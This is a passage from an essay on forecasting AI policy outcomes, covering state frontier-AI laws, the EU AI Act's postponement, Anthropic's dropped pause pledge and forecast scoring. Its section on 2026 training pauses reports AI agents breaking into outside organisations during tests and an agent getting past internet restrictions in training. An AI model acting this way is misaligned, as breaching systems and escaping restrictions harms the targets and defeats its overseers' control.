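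Lineage would have helped more in forecasting what the laws contain. New York's bill originally differed from California's in its definitions, obligations and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it subject to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois then adopted a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

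So earlier laws clearly shaped the text of later ones, though we can't tell from the counts whether they made adoption more likely. Someone who had read California's law in late 2025 could have predicted most of Illinois's. The exception is its requirement for independent audits, which advocates had failed to get into either earlier law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, so ideas may also be spreading back to the state that acted first.

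### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act puts its most demanding duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

In mid-2025, a no-change forecaster would have expected the EU AI Act's original dates to hold, because the Act had kept to its schedule so far. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out that its bans on certain uses of AI started on time in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* calls the Omnibus the first major revision to how the EU puts the Act into effect. After two deadlines met out of two, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next will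 be delayed. A forecaster who looked at other EU laws would have given a higher chance of delay, because the EU had already postponed its rules on medical devices and deforestation.

A state-based forecaster would have looked at whether preparations for the Act were on track. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Both problems were visible before the law changed. They made the original date hard to meet, but they didn't show whether the EU would postpone it or let companies struggle.

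By late April 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had both adopted positions and scheduled negotiations, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026). In May, after the agreement to delay, Skadden's *AI Act State of Play* (2026) suggested that companies might want to reorder their compliance work. From then on, the main risk to the forecast of a delay was that the formalities would not be finished by the August deadline. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

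The methods again give different forecasts of whether the new dates will hold. Legal 500 points out that the EU chose fixed dates instead of linking them to the publication of standards, and advises companies not to plan on another extension. But the EU has postponed its medical-device rules and its deforestation rules twice each. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the AI Act are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. If so, some of the pressure that caused the delay will remain in 2027. Progress on the standards is probably the best indicator to watch.

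### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

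By the end of January 2026, the pledge had lasted about 28 months. Lindy's law, which Alexander applied to AI trends, gives it a 28/40, or 70%, chance of lasting another year and a 3% chance of ending in the next month. The policy's history also suggested that the pledge would survive, because Anthropic had kept it when rewriting the policy in October 2024. Pierson's argument that commitments become harder to reverse as other people build on them supported the same forecast.

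A state-based forecaster could have considered what a company would lose by pausing. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its nearest rivals, so a leader that paused for even three months could have lost its place. That was a good reason to give the pledge a lower chance of surviving than Lindy's law implies. How much lower is a guess, because too few companies have made such a pledge to estimate how often they abandon one under pressure.

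### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause.

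Suppose that none of the three leading companies had paused training for this kind of reason in the three years before July. Laplace's rule then gives each company a 1 in 11 chance of doing so in a year, and about a 13% chance that at least one of them would in the second half of 2026. A state-based forecaster would instead have estimated the chance of a serious incident and the chance that a company would pause in response. If these were 30% and 50%, the forecast would have been 15%, nearly the same as the base rate. But once the incident became public, the state-based forecast would have risen to 50%, while the base rate would hardly have changed.

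Metaculus, a forecasting platform, used the same kind of branching in a workshop on US policy. Its forecasters thought that meaningful federal action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but that an AI incident would make it more likely. Incidents did happen, but in October 2026 an Associated Press report, published by Boston 25 News as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Companies reacted to the incidents within weeks, so a forecaster needs different probabilities for a response from companies and from legislatures.

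OpenAI's first pause may have made its second easier, because its staff had learned how to stop and restart training. Or the company may have paused twice only because its models escaped twice. Heckman described the problem of distinguishing these explanations, and two pauses can't resolve it.

The pauses also show that written promises are a weak indicator of behaviour. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, but it paused some training within about six months. That pause was much narrower than the one it had promised.

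### Why a forecast of no change scores well

Forecasters often score yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. A no-change forecaster says 0%, and so scores 0 in every quiet year and 1 when the event happens, an average of 0.05. Someone who correctly says 5% scores 0.0025 in a quiet year and 0.9025 when it happens, an average of 0.0475. If the true chance is p, the expected scores are

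no-change forecast: p

correct probability: p(1 − p)

The difference is p², or 0.0025 here. The better forecaster's average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 300 independent questions. The no-change forecaster has about an even chance of a perfect record over 13 years. Similarly, anyone who said at the start of 2026 that no further state would adopt a frontier-AI law was right about 47 of 48 states.

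Forecasts with similar scores can differ greatly in usefulness. If preparing for a new law costs a company $1 million and being unprepared would cost $50 million, the company should prepare whenever the chance of the law passing is above 2%. It would therefore prepare if it relied on a forecast of 5%, but not if it relied on a forecast of 0%.

Metaculus also uses a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. If q is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, then

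score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q)

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores zero. A forecast of 1% gains 99 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 564 if it does. A forecast of 5% gains 93 or loses 332. A forecast of 0% loses an infinite number of points if the event happens, so forecasters who expect no change have to decide how sure they are.

Deadlines also make late forecasts look accurate. In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 26% chance of action by the end of the year on the question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. With about seven months left, that is about a 4% chance each month, if the chance stays constant. Even if nothing happens and no new information arrives, the forecast should fall to 4% by the start of December. Traders who lower their forecasts correctly as the deadline approaches will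 finish close to zero on most questions about new laws, and their final forecasts will look very accurate.

### The record on AI policy questions

Five resolved questions show this problem. Two are RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* and its *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*. Another two are Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) and its *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024). The last, also on Metaculus, comes from RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*

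| Event | Crowd's final forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | no | 0.0001 |
| New US export controls on AI in 2025 | 5% | no | 0.0025 |
| California enacts SB 1047 before October 2024 | 1% | no | 0.0001 |
| A president revokes or amends Biden's AI order before November 2028 | 88.5% | yes | 0.0132 |
| EU AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% | yes | 0.0001 |

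The average of 0.003 looks very good, but it comes from final forecasts, some of which were made when the answer was nearly or completely known. A strict no-change forecast would have missed the last two events and averaged 0.4.

The question on export controls shows how much the timing of a forecast matters. In December 2025, three weeks before the deadline, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a crowd forecast of 10%, down 45 points since 9 May. The May forecast was therefore about 55%, which gives a Brier score of 0.30, worse than always saying 50%.

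Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, the day before the Metaculus question closed. The crowd's final forecast of a 1% chance that the bill would become law may therefore partly reflect news of the veto. That forecast alone would earn about 99 points on the logarithmic score. Averaged over the life of the question, the crowd earned 19.9 points, the same as a constant forecast of a 57% chance that the bill would fail, which is a little better than a coin toss.

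Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* also weighed a base rate against present conditions. One side started from the 15% of bills that Newsom usually vetoed, while the other pointed to his national ambitions and to pressure from technology companies and senior Democrats. About ten days before the veto, a related market listed on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 75%. The market's Brier score was 0.06, against 0.72 for the base rate. However, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the same session, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. The base rate may therefore have been a reasonable guide to ordinary bills but a poor one to a bill as contested as SB 1047.

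Results also depend on definitions. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative didn't count it because it regulates the publication of images rather than AI systems. Under a slightly looser definition, the crowd's 1% forecast would have been badly wrong.

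Forecasters do occasionally predict an abrupt change. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews State of AI's earlier prediction that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Within two months, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. State of AI counts the first half of its prediction as correct, which is slightly generous because the order didn't itself ban the laws. The half about the Supreme Court is still unresolved.

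No larger collection of scores shows how good forecasters are at AI policy. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus found that its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with better records had 0.182. Both are somewhat better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. But laws are only one of eight subjects in that collection, and Metaculus didn't score them separately. Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023), a series of 42 questions, would suit such a test, but it has no published overall score.

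### Backtests on bills

The best tests of legislative forecasting cover bills on every subject. Nay trained a model on earlier Congresses, predicted the outcome of every bill in the next one, and repeated this through the 113th Congress. A model that always predicted failure would have been right 96.4% of the time, so he forecast probabilities instead. The forecasts were always best when the model used both a bill's text and its political context, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party.

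Eidelman and colleagues predicted which bills would reach the floor of a state legislature, using more than a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Their model combined each bill's text with facts about the legislature and the sponsors, and was on average 18% more accurate than baselines built separately for each state. Reaching the floor is only one step towards becoming law, so this result doesn't directly apply to predicting enactment.

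Both forecast from present indicators, with weights learned from history, like the rules that connect computation to capability. They support looking at a bill's text and sponsors as well as its base rate. Neither tests whether earlier adoptions in other states improve a forecast. There are only a handful of AI safety bills each session, which is too few to run the same backtest on them alone.

Laws on children's use of chatbots could soon provide more data. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that other states might use the new California and New York laws as models when their legislatures reconvene in 2027. Before those sessions start, a forecaster could record two probabilities that each state will pass such a law, one based only on party control and pending bills and the other also counting earlier adoptions by other states. The forecaster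 could then compare the two sets of forecasts' scores when the sessions end.
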